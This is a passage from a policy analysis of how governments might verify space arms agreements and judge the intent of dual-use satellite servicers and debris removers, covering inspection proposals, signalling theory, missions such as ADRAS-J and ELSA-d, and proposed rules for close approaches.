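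By August 2018 the two sides were deadlocked. The news site SpaceWar reported that the American ambassador, Robert Wood, called the draft "extremely flawed" and beyond repair, while the Russian and Chinese delegates insisted on their good intentions and urged Washington to help write a text everyone could accept. The draft would take effect only if all five permanent members of the Security Council ratified it, so the United States alone could block it.

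### Inspectors in orbit and at the launch pad

Verification need not catch every violation. *Constant Vigilance?*, a 2023 study for UNIDIR by Azcárate Ortega, Cesari and Revill, describes the usual standard as detecting significant violations before they threaten a state's core security. Several past proposals would have collected evidence that tracking cannot provide.

Canada's PAXSAT study in the 1980s proposed a small group of satellites with sensors that would examine other satellites and work out their function. At close range, cameras could have shown a robotic arm, engine nozzles and antennas, and a receiver could have picked up radio signals, but the fuel tanks, the software and the operator's orders would have stayed hidden. PAXSAT would also have raised the suspicion it was meant to relieve, because its satellites would themselves have been inspectors flying up to foreign spacecraft.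 The owners of those spacecraft would have had to trust whoever commanded PAXSAT.

In 1978, France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, whose satellites would have photographed the ground so that governments without spy satellites could check compliance with arms treaties and follow crises. Neither superpower supported the idea. To help verify a ban on space weapons, the agency could have counted launches and watched activity at launch sites. But a spacecraft normally leaves the ground inside a closed shell, so the pictures would not have shown whether it had a robotic arm, let alone what the arm was for.

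The Soviet Union made the most intrusive offer in 1988, when it proposed an International Space Inspectorate that would examine spacecraft before launch to verify that no state was putting weapons of any kind into orbit. Inspectors could have seen the arm and its tools, measured the engines and tanks, and looked for explosives. They would have had a good chance of noticing whatever Cosmos 2543 later used to release its projectile. A state that wanted to attack satellites would then have needed to use equipment that also had a peaceful purpose.

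Pre-launch inspection can't establish how dual-use equipment will be used. The thruster that holds a satellite in position can also push it into another one, and measuring its thrust doesn't reveal which use its owner intends. An inspection certificate could also become outdated, because operators can load new software after launch, and those of the Mission Robotic Vehicle can add new tools.

Existing law provides little basis for inspecting spacecraft. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues cite Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for inspections in space, but that article covers installations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so it gives no state the right to inspect a satellite in orbit.

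### What makes a dual-use technology hard to control

Nuclear reactors, rockets and ships all have both civilian and military uses, and governments have managed to limit the military versions of each. Vaynman and Volpe therefore argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that dual use comes in degrees. How easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use matters, as does the technology's integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

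Distinguishability depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. When it is low, verifying a treaty requires closer inspection. High integration makes inspection dangerous because inspectors checking one thing can learn about many others. Vaynman and Volpe applied this analysis to 24 technologies, some in more than one period.

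| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, and space systems after 1970: no agreements |

Of the five cases placed in the bottom right corner, called the "dead zone", only biotechnology has a treaty, and that treaty has no verification provisions.

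By their account, space technology entered the dead zone during the 1970s. Early satellites did few jobs, and military ones looked and behaved differently from civilian ones. A 1966 American report on Soviet bombs in orbit concluded that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program", which helps explain why the United States accepted the Outer Space Treaty's nuclear ban without inspectors. Countries then built space stations and the Shuttle, which could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites for much more of their work.

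In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that anti-satellite capabilities were inherent in systems built for other missions, so nobody could verify a comprehensive ban. It warned that the information disclosed during inspections could "create an unacceptable risk". These statements show that officials had both problems in mind. They are weaker evidence that the problems decided the outcome, because the administration was developing its own anti-satellite missile and had reasons to stress the difficulties.

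The wider evidence has a similar weakness. Vaynman and Volpe themselves graded the technologies, already knowing how the negotiations had ended. They also count the lack of a treaty on motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, although few governments probably wanted one.

Their best example is the long-range missile, which changed category as it became easier to distinguish from a space rocket. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. Over the following years missiles moved into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads at well-known sites. American intelligence could then tell them apart, and the first limits on long-range missiles, in the 1970s, did not rely on inspectors.

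Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, had attributed the same change to better satellite surveillance. If that was enough, better telescopes might one day make a ban on space weapons verifiable, but they will not if the hardware had to diverge first. The later explanation, based on hardware, has better evidence on this point, because in 1962 American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch facilities and still could not separate the civilian programme from the military one.

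### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman's main argument concerns what inspection costs the side that allows it. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to monitor it. An agreement would save both the expense of an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can pass some of that saving to the other as a reward for keeping its word. Secret arming is not worth the risk if

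δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here k is the cost of one attempt at arming, λ is the chance that it succeeds, and G is what the cheat gains by succeeding rather than being caught and punished. S is the largest reward the other state could offer, and δ, which is a little below 1, discounts future payoffs. τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose, since the other state finds out if the arming succeeds or if its monitors notice the attempt.

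If λ is 0.1, k is 1, G is 60, S is 10 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 5. Monitors must then be able to catch at least 44 per cent of unsuccessful attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

There is also a limit to how much access a state can safely allow. Inspectors may learn where its defences are weak, and at some point the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. If that limit is below the minimum access its rival needs, no agreement is possible. If the rival can learn enough by spying, it doesn't need inspectors. This was roughly the case with battleships in the 1920s, because nobody could build one without foreign governments hearing of it.

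Iraq shows how the two requirements can conflict. To verify that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, although he no longer had any.

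That mistake is a reason to be cautious about one of the indicators that Azcárate Ortega and colleagues suggest. They list "unduly secretive" space facilities as a possible sign that a state is breaking its obligations. They say no single indicator is enough for a verdict, but secrecy deserves particularly little weight, because a state that is meeting its obligations may still have much to keep secret.

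The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles balanced the two requirements. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not tolerate them on its own territory, so the negotiators settled for narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor checked whether each departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third party that would report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it, and after Iraq they might reasonably worry that others were reading its files.

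### A debris remover under inspection

Frigoli observes in *Between Active Debris Removal and Space-Based Weapons* (2019) that the same technology could remove debris from orbit or damage working satellites. Vaynman and Volpe use a similar example, a net. A debris remover is therefore a good test of both theories, though neither fits it perfectly.

On most of Vaynman and Volpe's measures, a remover is hard to distinguish from a weapon. Both use the same arm, which engineers develop by practising on objects that do not cooperate. Converting a remover into a weapon may take only a new command. Deployment is the exception, at least in low orbit, where changing orbital planes uses a lot of fuel. A remover working among old rocket stages, far from the plane of any military satellite, could not quickly attack one. In the geostationary ring, dead and working satellites follow nearly the same path,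 so this difference mostly disappears.

Integration is harder to judge because space technology as a whole has many uses, but debris removers are few, expensive and specialised, more like nuclear plants. The theory therefore implies that states could accept intrusive inspection of them, which seems plausible for a commercial remover with few military secrets aboard. But inspecting declared removers would not verify a ban on space weapons, because a state could declare a weapon as something else. Inspectors would also have to examine communications and reconnaissance satellites, which states would resist for fear of disclosing military secrets. So the dead zone is a reasonable description of the PPWT's problem, but a limited arrangement for removers is more feasible than it suggests.

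Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that enough access would always expose cheating, so that τ could rise to 1, which is doubtful for debris removers. The assumption is reasonable for a missile ban, where inspectors can look for the missiles themselves. Under a treaty that permits debris removers, the violation would be a decision to use a permitted machine for an attack, so inspectors would have no forbidden object to find. If complete access to the spacecraft revealed preparations for an attack only one time in five, τ could not exceed 0.2. The earlier example needs 0.44, so no agreement would hold, even if the remover's owner had no secrets.

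Inspectors could learn more about a satellite's purpose from its control centre, where people write the orders, than from the spacecraft. But the centre may also hold encryption keys and the schedules of other satellites, which would make it the most dangerous place to let inspectors visit. Even there, inspectors would find no hostile order if the government had not yet decided to attack.

A treaty could avoid the question of purpose by banning every spacecraft that can grip another without its cooperation. Inspectors could enforce this fairly well, because an arm is easy to see before launch, but the ban would also end most debris removal. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar choice that governments faced in the years between the world wars, when banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, could have made armies easier to monitor, but the loss to the economy might have been too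 great. As a compromise, designers could try building a remover that can grip only a special plate, which would be fitted to satellites before launch. It would be less of a threat to other satellites, though it could still ram them, and it could not remove the dead satellites and rocket stages already in orbit, because they have no plate.

Short of a ban, inspection can put limits on what a remover is able to do. For a spacecraft with a mass of m₀ when fuelled and m₁ when empty, whose engine expels gas at speed u, the greatest possible change in velocity is

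Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁).

Suppose a remover has a mass of 1,000 kilograms, including 200 of fuel, and its engine expels gas at 3,000 metres per second. It can change its velocity by at most about 670 metres per second. In low orbit, using all of that to turn would change the direction of its path by about five degrees. An inspector could compare this figure with the declared job, much as chemical inspectors compare quantities with purposes, and ask why a remover hired for a small task carried ten times the fuel it needed.

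The limit would not last for ever, because Shijian-25 has probably shown that one Chinese satellite can refuel another in orbit, and Cosmos 2612 needed no fuel for the slow drift that brought its orbital plane about two degrees closer to X36's. The calculation also would not reveal the spacecraft's intent towards satellites within its reach, since an honest remover and a hostile one could approach them equally well.

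Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities for technologies in the dead zone, where they expect military AI to fall. UN diplomats have been discussing such limits for satellites. The drawback, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. With a debris remover, the damage might be the loss of an early-warning satellite, so a useful rule would have to apply while the spacecraft was still approaching, before its arm touched anything.

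## What do declarations, consent and costly restraint prove?

Telescopes and inspectors cannot determine what a servicing spacecraft is for, so honest operators have tried to make their purpose believable by announcing what they will do, getting permission from the target's owner, and giving up abilities that an attacker would want. Companies that hope to sell debris removal have the most reason to do this, since they need governments to license a spacecraft that could also be used as a weapon.

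An announcement alone proves very little, because a hostile operator can publish a harmless plan as easily as an honest operator can. It becomes evidence if outsiders can check it, or if keeping to it would require an attacker to give up something that an honest operator can do without.

### Missions that brought their own debris

RemoveDEBRIS was a 100-kilogram satellite that tested a net and a harpoon in 2018 and 2019. The European Commission funded it, the Surrey Space Centre led the ten partners that built and ran it, and the UK Space Agency regulated it. Forshaw, Aglietti and colleagues published the design in detail in *The active space debris removal mission RemoveDebris. Part 1* (2020). The satellite released two small satellites of its own as artificial debris. Using real debris would have required permission from its owner and a propulsion system to reach it.

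The RemoveDEBRIS satellite carried a harpoon but could not fly up to another satellite. It fired the harpoon at a panel on the end of its own boom, 1.5 metres away. It started from the International Space Station's orbit, about 400 kilometres up, where the team expected air drag to bring it down within two years even if its drag sail failed. The team chose this arrangement for cost, safety and ease of licensing, but it should also have reassured a suspicious foreign government.

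NASA reviewed the satellite's safety because astronauts would handle it aboard the station. The harpoon would fire only after separate "arm" and "fire" commands, and a door in front of it stayed shut until controllers opened it. These precautions guard against accidents, but they are not evidence of the operator's purpose, since the same operator sends every command. The review did, however, let a government that had not built the hardware examine it.

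*Airbus Active Debris Removal Projects*, a paper by Hall, Allen and colleagues for a NATO research meeting, reports that the harpoon test worked. An 80-gram titanium projectile hit the panel at about 19 metres per second and stayed attached. The net caught its target at about 11 metres instead of the planned 7, after the target had veered off course. Outsiders could follow the orbit, but the pictures of the harpoon test came from the satellite's own cameras.

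China planned a very similar experiment. Its NEO-1 satellite, launched in April 2021, was to release a piece of mock debris and catch it in a net. Secure World Foundation lists the mission's status as unknown. Forshaw and colleagues likewise found no published results from Aolong-1, a Chinese satellite launched in 2016 to test capture with a robotic arm. Foreign observers have more reason to wonder about these two missions than about RemoveDEBRIS, mainly because their operators published so little.

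ELSA-d, from the Japanese company Astroscale, also launched with its own target. The servicer went up in March 2021 with a smaller "client" satellite and used a magnet to grip a plate on it. The UK Space Agency licensed both spacecraft (Astroscale, *ELSA-d mission licence approved by UK Space Agency*, 2021). According to *Licensing IOS/ADR Missions in the UK* (Aloia, 2024), the regulator reviewed the company's finances, the design, the radio frequencies and the environmental effects, and set specific conditions on security and cybersecurity.

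Japan registered the mission, which launched from Baikonur in Kazakhstan on a Russian rocket. Aloia therefore lists Britain, Japan, Kazakhstan and Russia as launching states, which share liability for any damage. The choice of rocket is mildly reassuring, since a state would probably avoid handing a secret weapon to another country for launch.

The European Space Agency also tracked ELSA-d with lasers in return for images from the mission, according to *Astroscale's Active Debris Removal Services* (Forshaw, 2024). This gave a body outside the company its own measurements of the spacecraft. But Forshaw lists an understanding of the "limits and shortcomings" of ground-based tracking among the mission's results, so even a friendly observer with good instruments could not see everything that happened at close range.

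### ADRAS-J and a real piece of debris

Astroscale's next mission, ADRAS-J, approached the upper stage of a Japanese H-IIA rocket that had been drifting for fifteen years since its launch in January 2009. The stage was 11 metres long and weighed about three tonnes. Japan's space agency, JAXA, commissioned the visit. ADRAS-J had licences from both Japan and New Zealand, according to Iwamoto (2024), in *Transforming the Future of the Space Economy and Sustainability through On-orbit Servicing*.

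The Japanese government published a short declaration, *Information for transparency regarding the implementation of on-orbit services* (2024). It identifies the target by its catalogue number and lists the planned work as rendezvous, close approach, photography and departure, with no capture or docking. It also discloses an experiment to slow the target's tumbling with exhaust from ADRAS-J's thrusters, and a spacecraft that can do this can also disturb another satellite without touching it.

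Anyone could check part of the declaration. Its two sets of orbital elements, from late February and late March 2024, imply that ADRAS-J climbed about 21 kilometres in between, towards a target at roughly 600 kilometres. The elements added little to the public catalogue. Naming the target was more useful because observers then knew in advance where the spacecraft was supposed to go. A turn towards anything else would have contradicted the declaration while there was still time to ask about it.

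The dates were a poorer test. The declaration gave late April 2024 as the end of the mission, but ADRAS-J didn't come within 50 metres of the rocket stage until May, and it flew around the stage in July. JAXA's *CRD2 Phase I / ADRAS-J Update* (2024) announced the release of the July pictures. The spacecraft later approached to about 15 metres, as Reim reported in *Astroscale ADRAS-J Approaches To Within 15 m Of Derelict Rocket*. The government's page for the mission, *Information and Applying for a Permission Related to the Launching of Spacecraft*, now gives late November 2024 as the end and adds an operation in July 2025. An observer who treated the first end date as a promise would have raised an alarm over a benign mission that was running late.

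Consent was easy to get because everyone whose permission mattered was Japanese, whether the target belonged to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries or JAXA. Reim describes it as a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries rocket body, and the declaration lists both organisations among those Astroscale would tell about any anomaly. ADRAS-J's predicted positions went to two American tracking companies, LeoLabs and SpaceNav, and to the US military's space operations centre. A Chinese or Russian analyst had only the declaration, the public catalogue and whatever their own country's sensors could detect.

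### Rules for servicers

Much of this openness follows principles that the industry wrote for itself. In November 2018, CONFERS, a trade group that DARPA initially helped fund, published guiding principles that call for consensual, lawful, responsible and transparent operations. In comments to the US Department of Commerce, CONFERS (2023) quoted the transparency principle, under which operators notify the relevant governments of the "general nature, conduct, locations, and results" of their work and coordinate with anyone it could reasonably affect. One declared purpose of the group's standards is to "clarify intent about the dual-use activities", according to Weeden (2020), in *Update on the Consortium for Execution of Rendezvous and Servicing Operations (CONFERS)*.

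CONFERS's principles and standards are not binding by themselves. Membership is a very weak sign of good faith, because the annual fee in 2020 was only 500 to 2,500 dollars, which any government with a weapons programme could pay through a front company.

The group's draft became an international standard, ISO 24330, *Space systems* (2022). Experts from Russia and Ukraine helped revise the draft. The standard requires insurance, a way to tell the public promptly about mishaps, and reasonable efforts to communicate with outsiders who have safety concerns about a servicer's "intentions". It calls for a "crawl, walk, run" approach to new techniques before anyone tries them in sensitive places such as the geostationary ring. SpaceLogistics had already done roughly this, docking its first servicer with a client just above the ring in 2020 and its second within the ring in 2021.

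The ISO standard defines a client as an organisation that contracts for the service, and the serviced object as the client's property, so it describes visits that somebody has asked for. It assumes that operators will notify their governments but leaves the duty to do so to national law.

Japan introduced such a duty in November 2021 with *Japan's Guidelines on a License to Operate a Spacecraft Performing On-Orbit Servicing* (2021). The operator needs a contract with the client or the client's consent, and must respect the rules of the country that registered the target. It must also publish the main features of the mission and share its positions and manoeuvres with designated tracking organisations. Paint and insulation must not make the servicer untrackable from the ground. A government study group had explained in *On the Study Report by the Sub-WG on On-Orbit Servicing* (2021) that such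 rules were needed because a servicer could cause harmful interference "if misused". In March 2026 the Japanese government approved a bill to cover on-orbit servicing in its main space law, according to National Law Review's *Japan Shifts to Next‑Generation Space Transportation Regulation with Space Activities Act Amendment* (2026).

New Zealand went further by making the CONFERS principles a condition of its permits. In *Active Debris Removal and On-Orbit Servicing Missions* (2023), the New Zealand Space Agency also asks for a communication plan to reduce the risk that other states will misread a servicer's behaviour and its operator's intent. The minister may forbid an operator to collect data on third parties' satellites. In Britain, a trial of the licensing process found that current laws do not explicitly address close-approach missions, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's *UK's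 first space sandbox*.

A licence shows that a government has looked at the mission and accepted responsibility for it. This is good evidence that the company is not reckless or dishonest, but much weaker evidence that the government's own intent is benign, since it would presumably license its own weapon. ADRAS-J's second licence, from New Zealand, was therefore stronger evidence for a foreign sceptic than the first, though New Zealand and Japan are on friendly terms.

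### When restraint carries information

Political scientists say an act can reveal an actor's aims if it is a costly signal, meaning one that a benign actor would be willing to send and a hostile one would avoid. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands by making a public commitment that voters at home would punish them for breaking. For a servicer, the money spent on obtaining a licence is a sunk cost, while a declaration that names its target ties the operator's hands.

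Fearon was interested in how states make their threats and commitments credible. A debris remover's operator has the opposite problem of convincing others that it is no threat. Let B be the benefit of being trusted, and let the cost of some restraint be c₁ for a benign operator and c₂ for a hostile one. The restraint separates the two if

c₁ < B < c₂.

Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to an operator. If the restraint imposes a burden of 4 on a benign operator and 15 on a hostile one, the benign operator accepts it and comes out 6 ahead, while the hostile one refuses because it would end up 5 behind. Anyone who sees the restraint can then infer that the operator is benign. If the burdens are 4 and 6, the hostile operator also accepts and comes out 4 ahead, so the restraint reveals nothing. If they are 12 and 15, neither operator accepts, and the benign one looks as suspicious as the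 hostile one.

The example assumes that trust is worth the same to both operators, which may be wrong. An operator who wants to sit beside an early-warning satellite might value being trusted at 20, so even a cost of 15 would not deter it. Conversely, a cost that is the same for both can still separate them if the benign operator values trust more. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) found a related condition: trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A satellite operator that lets a rival examine its hardware takes such a risk, because the rival may use what it learns.

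Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two kinds of cost to Fearon's. One is the reducible cost, which a sender incurs at the start but can partly recover by following through. In Quek's experiments, every kind could improve credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. For satellites, this suggests a deposit that an operator gets back once outside trackers confirm that the mission went as declared. None of the three missions seems to have used one, and laboratory results may not carry over to governments.

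These measures will rarely separate benign from hostile operators perfectly, but they can still shift an estimate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90 per cent of benign operators publish their target in advance and only 30 per cent of hostile ones do. An observer who began with a 10 per cent estimate that an operator was hostile should lower it to about 4 per cent after seeing a declaration, and raise it to about 44 per cent if there is none. Silence is this informative only if openness is routine among benign operators. As long as many of them keep quiet, as military ones usually do, silence is weak evidence of hostility.

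### Which measures meet the condition?

Of the three, the target's consent comes closest to proving benign intent. An honest servicer needs a customer anyway, so asking for consent adds almost no burden, whereas an attacker can't get permission from a victim who knows what is planned. But consent is weaker evidence when the party giving it isn't independent of the party asking. The Soviet Union consented to its interceptors' attacks on its own targets, and China needed no one else's permission for Shijian-21 to tow a Chinese satellite. In the ELSA-d and ADRAS-J missions, too, the servicer and its target came from the same company or country. Intelsat's agreement to let an outside company dock with two of its working satellites is better evidence, because Intelsat could have lost them. However, the agreement covered only those two satellites, and a servicer with a genuine contract may pass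 many others on its way.

A live public stream of telemetry, the data a spacecraft sends home about its own condition, would reveal some of an honest operator's trade secrets and embarrass it when things went wrong. A hostile operator that intended to behave until it received an order would lose about as much, so this is close to the case of 4 and 6. The hostile operator could also falsify any readings that outsiders can't measure, such as how much fuel is left. The stream would still be useful as a warning, since an attacker might have to cut or fake it shortly before acting, but radio failures would sometimes cause false alarms.

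Outside observers make promises more expensive to break, so they are useful even if they aren't a separating signal themselves. Suppose a declaration costs 4 to make and comply with, and a liar who is exposed loses a further 20 in sanctions and lost business. If q is the chance that observers expose the lie, the liar's expected cost is 4 + 20q, which exceeds the benefit of 10 only when q is above 0.3. It probably is above 0.3 for a declared destination in low orbit, where amateurs and companies track most large objects. It may be close to zero for New Zealand's possible ban on collecting data about other people's satellites, because outsiders can't see what a camera has recorded.

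Insurance reveals little about an operator's purpose, even though it looks like a costly commitment. The British regulator required 60 million euros of cover a year for ELSA-d, and the government took on any liability above that. An honest company and a state-backed attacker would pay the same premium, and the attacker could treat it as a minor expense.

Japan's rule on paint and insulation places little burden on honest operators and would stop an attacker that relied on stealth. An attacker that approached its target in public view, as Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, would lose nothing by complying.

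Limits on fuel and reach can be far stronger evidence of benign intent, and RemoveDEBRIS is the best example. It lost little by having no propulsion because it had brought its targets along, but a weapon that had to reach its victim would have been useless without propulsion. A commercial remover can't copy this because it has to travel to its clients. It would lose more by giving up propulsion than it would gain in trust, as in the case of 12 and 15. A tank sized for one declared job is a more realistic limit, though outsiders would need to inspect the satellite before launch to confirm it.

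ELSA-d's magnet was another kind of limit, because it could grip only a satellite fitted with the right plate. Astroscale kept the magnet for ELSA-M, a commercial successor. For older debris, which has no plates, the company designed COSMIC, a variant of ELSA-M that uses a robotic arm instead of the magnet and can refuel in space. According to Forshaw's presentation, its intended targets are old British satellites weighing tens of kilograms. COSMIC has the greater public benefit, but it has to give up both limits and much of the reassurance they provided.

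### Misusing a commercial servicer

The companies that build removers have considered how someone might abuse them. Hall and colleagues, who work for Airbus, which made RemoveDEBRIS's net and harpoon, point out that an attacker could make a satellite useless without destroying it. A remover could attach an object that upsets the satellite's balance, so it can no longer point its camera accurately. The remover could also throw a net of shading or reflective material over the satellite to disrupt its power supply and temperature, or use its own radio as a jammer. These methods would create hardly any debris, so they might avoid the international reaction that follows a missile test.

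The same paper describes the ability to remove debris as a possible "passive deterrent", because a country that has it can respond in kind to actions against its own satellites. Foreign officials can read that passage as well as the paper's reassurances. De Selding reported in *When China, Russia, US, Europe debate space security* that debris removal came up as a perceived threat at a UN conference sponsored by all five permanent members of the Security Council. He thought that people in Japan, Europe or North America were unlikely to see it that way, but that the discussion changed once Russian and Chinese delegations joined it.

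A debris remover would arguably make a poor weapon. It can deal with only one satellite at a time, it approaches slowly, and trackers can watch it approach. ADRAS-J launched in February 2024 and did not get within 50 metres of its target until May. Hall and colleagues add that sending one cheap spacecraft against one expensive satellite is financially attractive, but sending tens of them against a constellation is much less so. A country that wanted to disable many satellites quickly would do better with jammers or cyberattacks.

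The case that removers make poor weapons is weaker for the satellites that governments worry about most. Early-warning satellites are few and expensive, and losing even one could matter in a crisis. ADRAS-J also moved slowly partly out of caution, because it was a first attempt near a tumbling object, and an attacker might be less cautious. A slow approach gives no protection once a servicer is already nearby for legitimate work. The limited value of removers as weapons is a good reason to let the industry develop under modest safeguards, but it doesn't justify letting any servicer park beside any satellite.

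### After an honest declaration

A declaration that is true when an operator makes it may later become false. An intruder who took over the control system, or a disloyal employee, could send a servicer somewhere its owner never intended. The British conditions for ELSA-d and the "enhanced cyber security measures" that Japan's study group wanted are sensible ways to reduce this risk, but they don't change what a declaration can prove, because an operator can vouch only for its own plans. The first public sign of a takeover would probably be a departure from the declared path, which is another reason to publish the path.

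The owner's plans can also change. Astroscale told the British Parliament that the US Space Force, Japan's defence ministry and several civilian space agencies had selected it for missions. Nothing about this is sinister, but a government that supervises and employs a servicing company could ask it for something else in a war. If disabling an enemy's satellite were worth 100 to a country at war, a penalty of 20 for breaking a declaration would not stop it. Commitments that rely on later punishment are therefore weakest in war, the situation other governments fear most.

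Physical limits last longer because they don't depend on who is in command or what they want. A debris remover with only enough fuel for its declared job still cannot go much further after a coup, a hack or a declaration of war, unless another spacecraft refuels it. RemoveDEBRIS could not have reached a foreign satellite, no matter who sent the commands.

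## Can rules of conduct replace judgements of intent?

An operator's promises can lapse when its plans change, and few spacecraft can be designed to be as harmless as RemoveDEBRIS. Governments could instead agree on what any satellite may do near another, and apply the same limits to a debris remover, an inspector and a weapon. A police officer can similarly enforce a speed limit without knowing where the driver is going. American negotiators proposed a flat ban on damaging satellites in 1979, but a country would break that ban only once it had damaged one. Many of the rules now under discussion would apply earlier, while one satellite is approaching another.

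In June 2026, after the first year of RAND's three-year project on dual-use satellites, McClintock and colleagues recommended rules about conduct. They advise governments to assume that every space system is dual-use and to stop trying to separate dual-use systems from others. They say rules should concern concrete activities and their effects. The rules could also consider intent, the user's identity and the spacecraft's design when someone can establish them definitively, which is rarely possible while a foreign satellite is approaching. They also recommend prioritizing progress over complete consensus and revising the rules as technology changes.

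When one satellite approaches another, rules based on activities are much more useful than rules based on effects. Effects come too late to prevent harm, and it can be hard to tell who caused them. Azcárate Ortega and Samson (2025) note in *Counterspace Capabilities* that physical attacks are relatively easy to attribute, whereas jamming, lasers and cyberattacks are often not. So the rules have to be based mainly on activities, and governments have to agree which ones.

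### Four proposals

*Mitigating Noncooperative RPOs in Geosynchronous Orbit* (Johnson, Roberts and Weeden, 2022) compares four ways of dealing with close approaches that a satellite's owner has not agreed to. It focuses on the geostationary ring, where governments keep satellites for missile warning and secure communications, but much of its reasoning also applies to low orbit.

Better tracking is the least controversial option. Two satellites in the ring can be extremely hard to tell apart through a ground telescope even when they are several kilometres from each other. The United States, China and Russia can watch to some extent from the ring itself, but they share little of what they see because so many of the visits are secret. Johnson and colleagues want a multilateral data-sharing system that includes adversaries, and they think a partly closed one is more realistic at first than a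 public one. Jessica West of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, said after a UN meeting in early 2023 that most states felt the need for better access to tracking data (Breaking Defense, *At UN meeting, space cooperation picks up momentum*, 2023). Tracking would make other rules enforceable, but it wouldn't settle which visits are acceptable.

Johnson and colleagues hope that governments could base agreed norms on a shared record of satellites' patterns of life. A pattern of life is the sequence of things a satellite normally does, such as holding its position, drifting or moving to a disposal orbit. Many satellites in the geostationary ring stay at one longitude for their whole working lives. Software can learn a satellite's pattern and flag departures from it.

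Russia's Luch is hard to judge by past practice. By 2022 it had stopped at more than twenty positions, which no other satellite in the American catalogue had done, so another stop would be normal for Luch but abnormal for any other satellite. China's Shijian-17 raises a different problem, because emergency repairs always break a routine. In July 2018 it manoeuvred extensively to reach Chinasat 1C, a Chinese communications satellite that had drifted out of its slot, probably after a fault. Shijian-17 seems to have been helping to diagnose the problem, though China has never confirmed this. A record of past practice would also show the United States, Russia and China repeatedly approaching other countries' satellites without coordination, so norms built on that record could permit the conduct that worries people.

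In 1986 Albert Wohlstetter and Brian Chow suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union divide the ring into red and blue keep-out zones. Too many countries now have military satellites there for that to work, and Chow later proposed zones around particular satellites instead. A state would declare, alone or by agreement, that it could treat an uninvited entry as a hostile threat and respond with extra scrutiny or even self-defence. Johnson and colleagues expect such zones to provide warning and a means of diplomatic pressure, but not to stop an attack or keep an inspector from waiting just outside.

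Several countries are already planning or building guardian satellites to protect other satellites. Some proposals would equip guardians with jammers, lasers or projectiles. Another relies only on the guardian's motion. The guardian flies in an orbit tilted relative to that of an approaching inspector satellite, so the inspector risks a collision if it comes within a certain distance. This could deter an inspector whose operator wants to keep it intact, but a collision would scatter debris close to the satellite the guardian was protecting.

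### How much warning a zone gives

The warning depends on the size of the zone and on how fast the visitor crosses it. Cosmos 2612 caught up with ICEYE-X36 in October 2026 from an orbit about 2.4 kilometres lower. If n is the rate at which the target goes round the Earth, in radians per second, a satellite that is lower by a height h gains on it at a speed of

v = (3/2)nh,

and crosses a zone of radius R in a time R/v. X36 completes 15.077 laps a day, according to Buitrago Montenegro, so n is about 0.0011. With h at 2,400 metres, the visitor gains about 4 metres per second. A zone with a radius of 50 kilometres would therefore give about three and a half hours' warning.

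A careful visitor would approach at that pace, but an attacker could approach faster. The table assumes that a spacecraft in the same orbit as X36, 50 kilometres behind it, fires its engine once at the edge of the zone.

| How it crosses the last 50 km | Velocity change needed to set off | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts in from an orbit 2.4 km lower on average | 1.3 m/s | 3.5 hours |
| Drifts in from an orbit 5.3 km lower on average | 2.9 m/s | 1.6 hours |
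| Dashes straight across | About 90 m/s | 10 minutes |

A spacecraft sent to grip X36 would need about the same velocity change again to brake after the dash, but one sent to ram it would not. A velocity change of ninety metres per second takes a lot of propellant, though Cosmos 2612 had already made changes totalling about twice that between May and October.

A visitor outside the zone may still be able to return quickly. On 27 October, Cosmos 2612 was 494 kilometres behind X36, nearly ten times the radius of the zone in this example. It could have returned within one orbit (about 95 minutes) with a velocity change of about 29 metres per second. Samson (2026) argues in *RPO Activities* that the velocity change a visitor needs is often a better guide to the threat than its distance. A zone defined by how soon a visitor could arrive would reflect this, but outsiders would have to estimate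 the visitor's remaining fuel.

The difficult part of the approach was getting into X36's orbital plane, which Cosmos 2612 did in May. A rule about sharing planes could therefore have given five months' warning instead of a few hours. However, benign satellites can share a plane by accident, as McDowell and Langbroek both thought possible at the time. Banning shared planes would be unreasonable, but a government could reasonably be asked to explain why its satellite is in another's plane.

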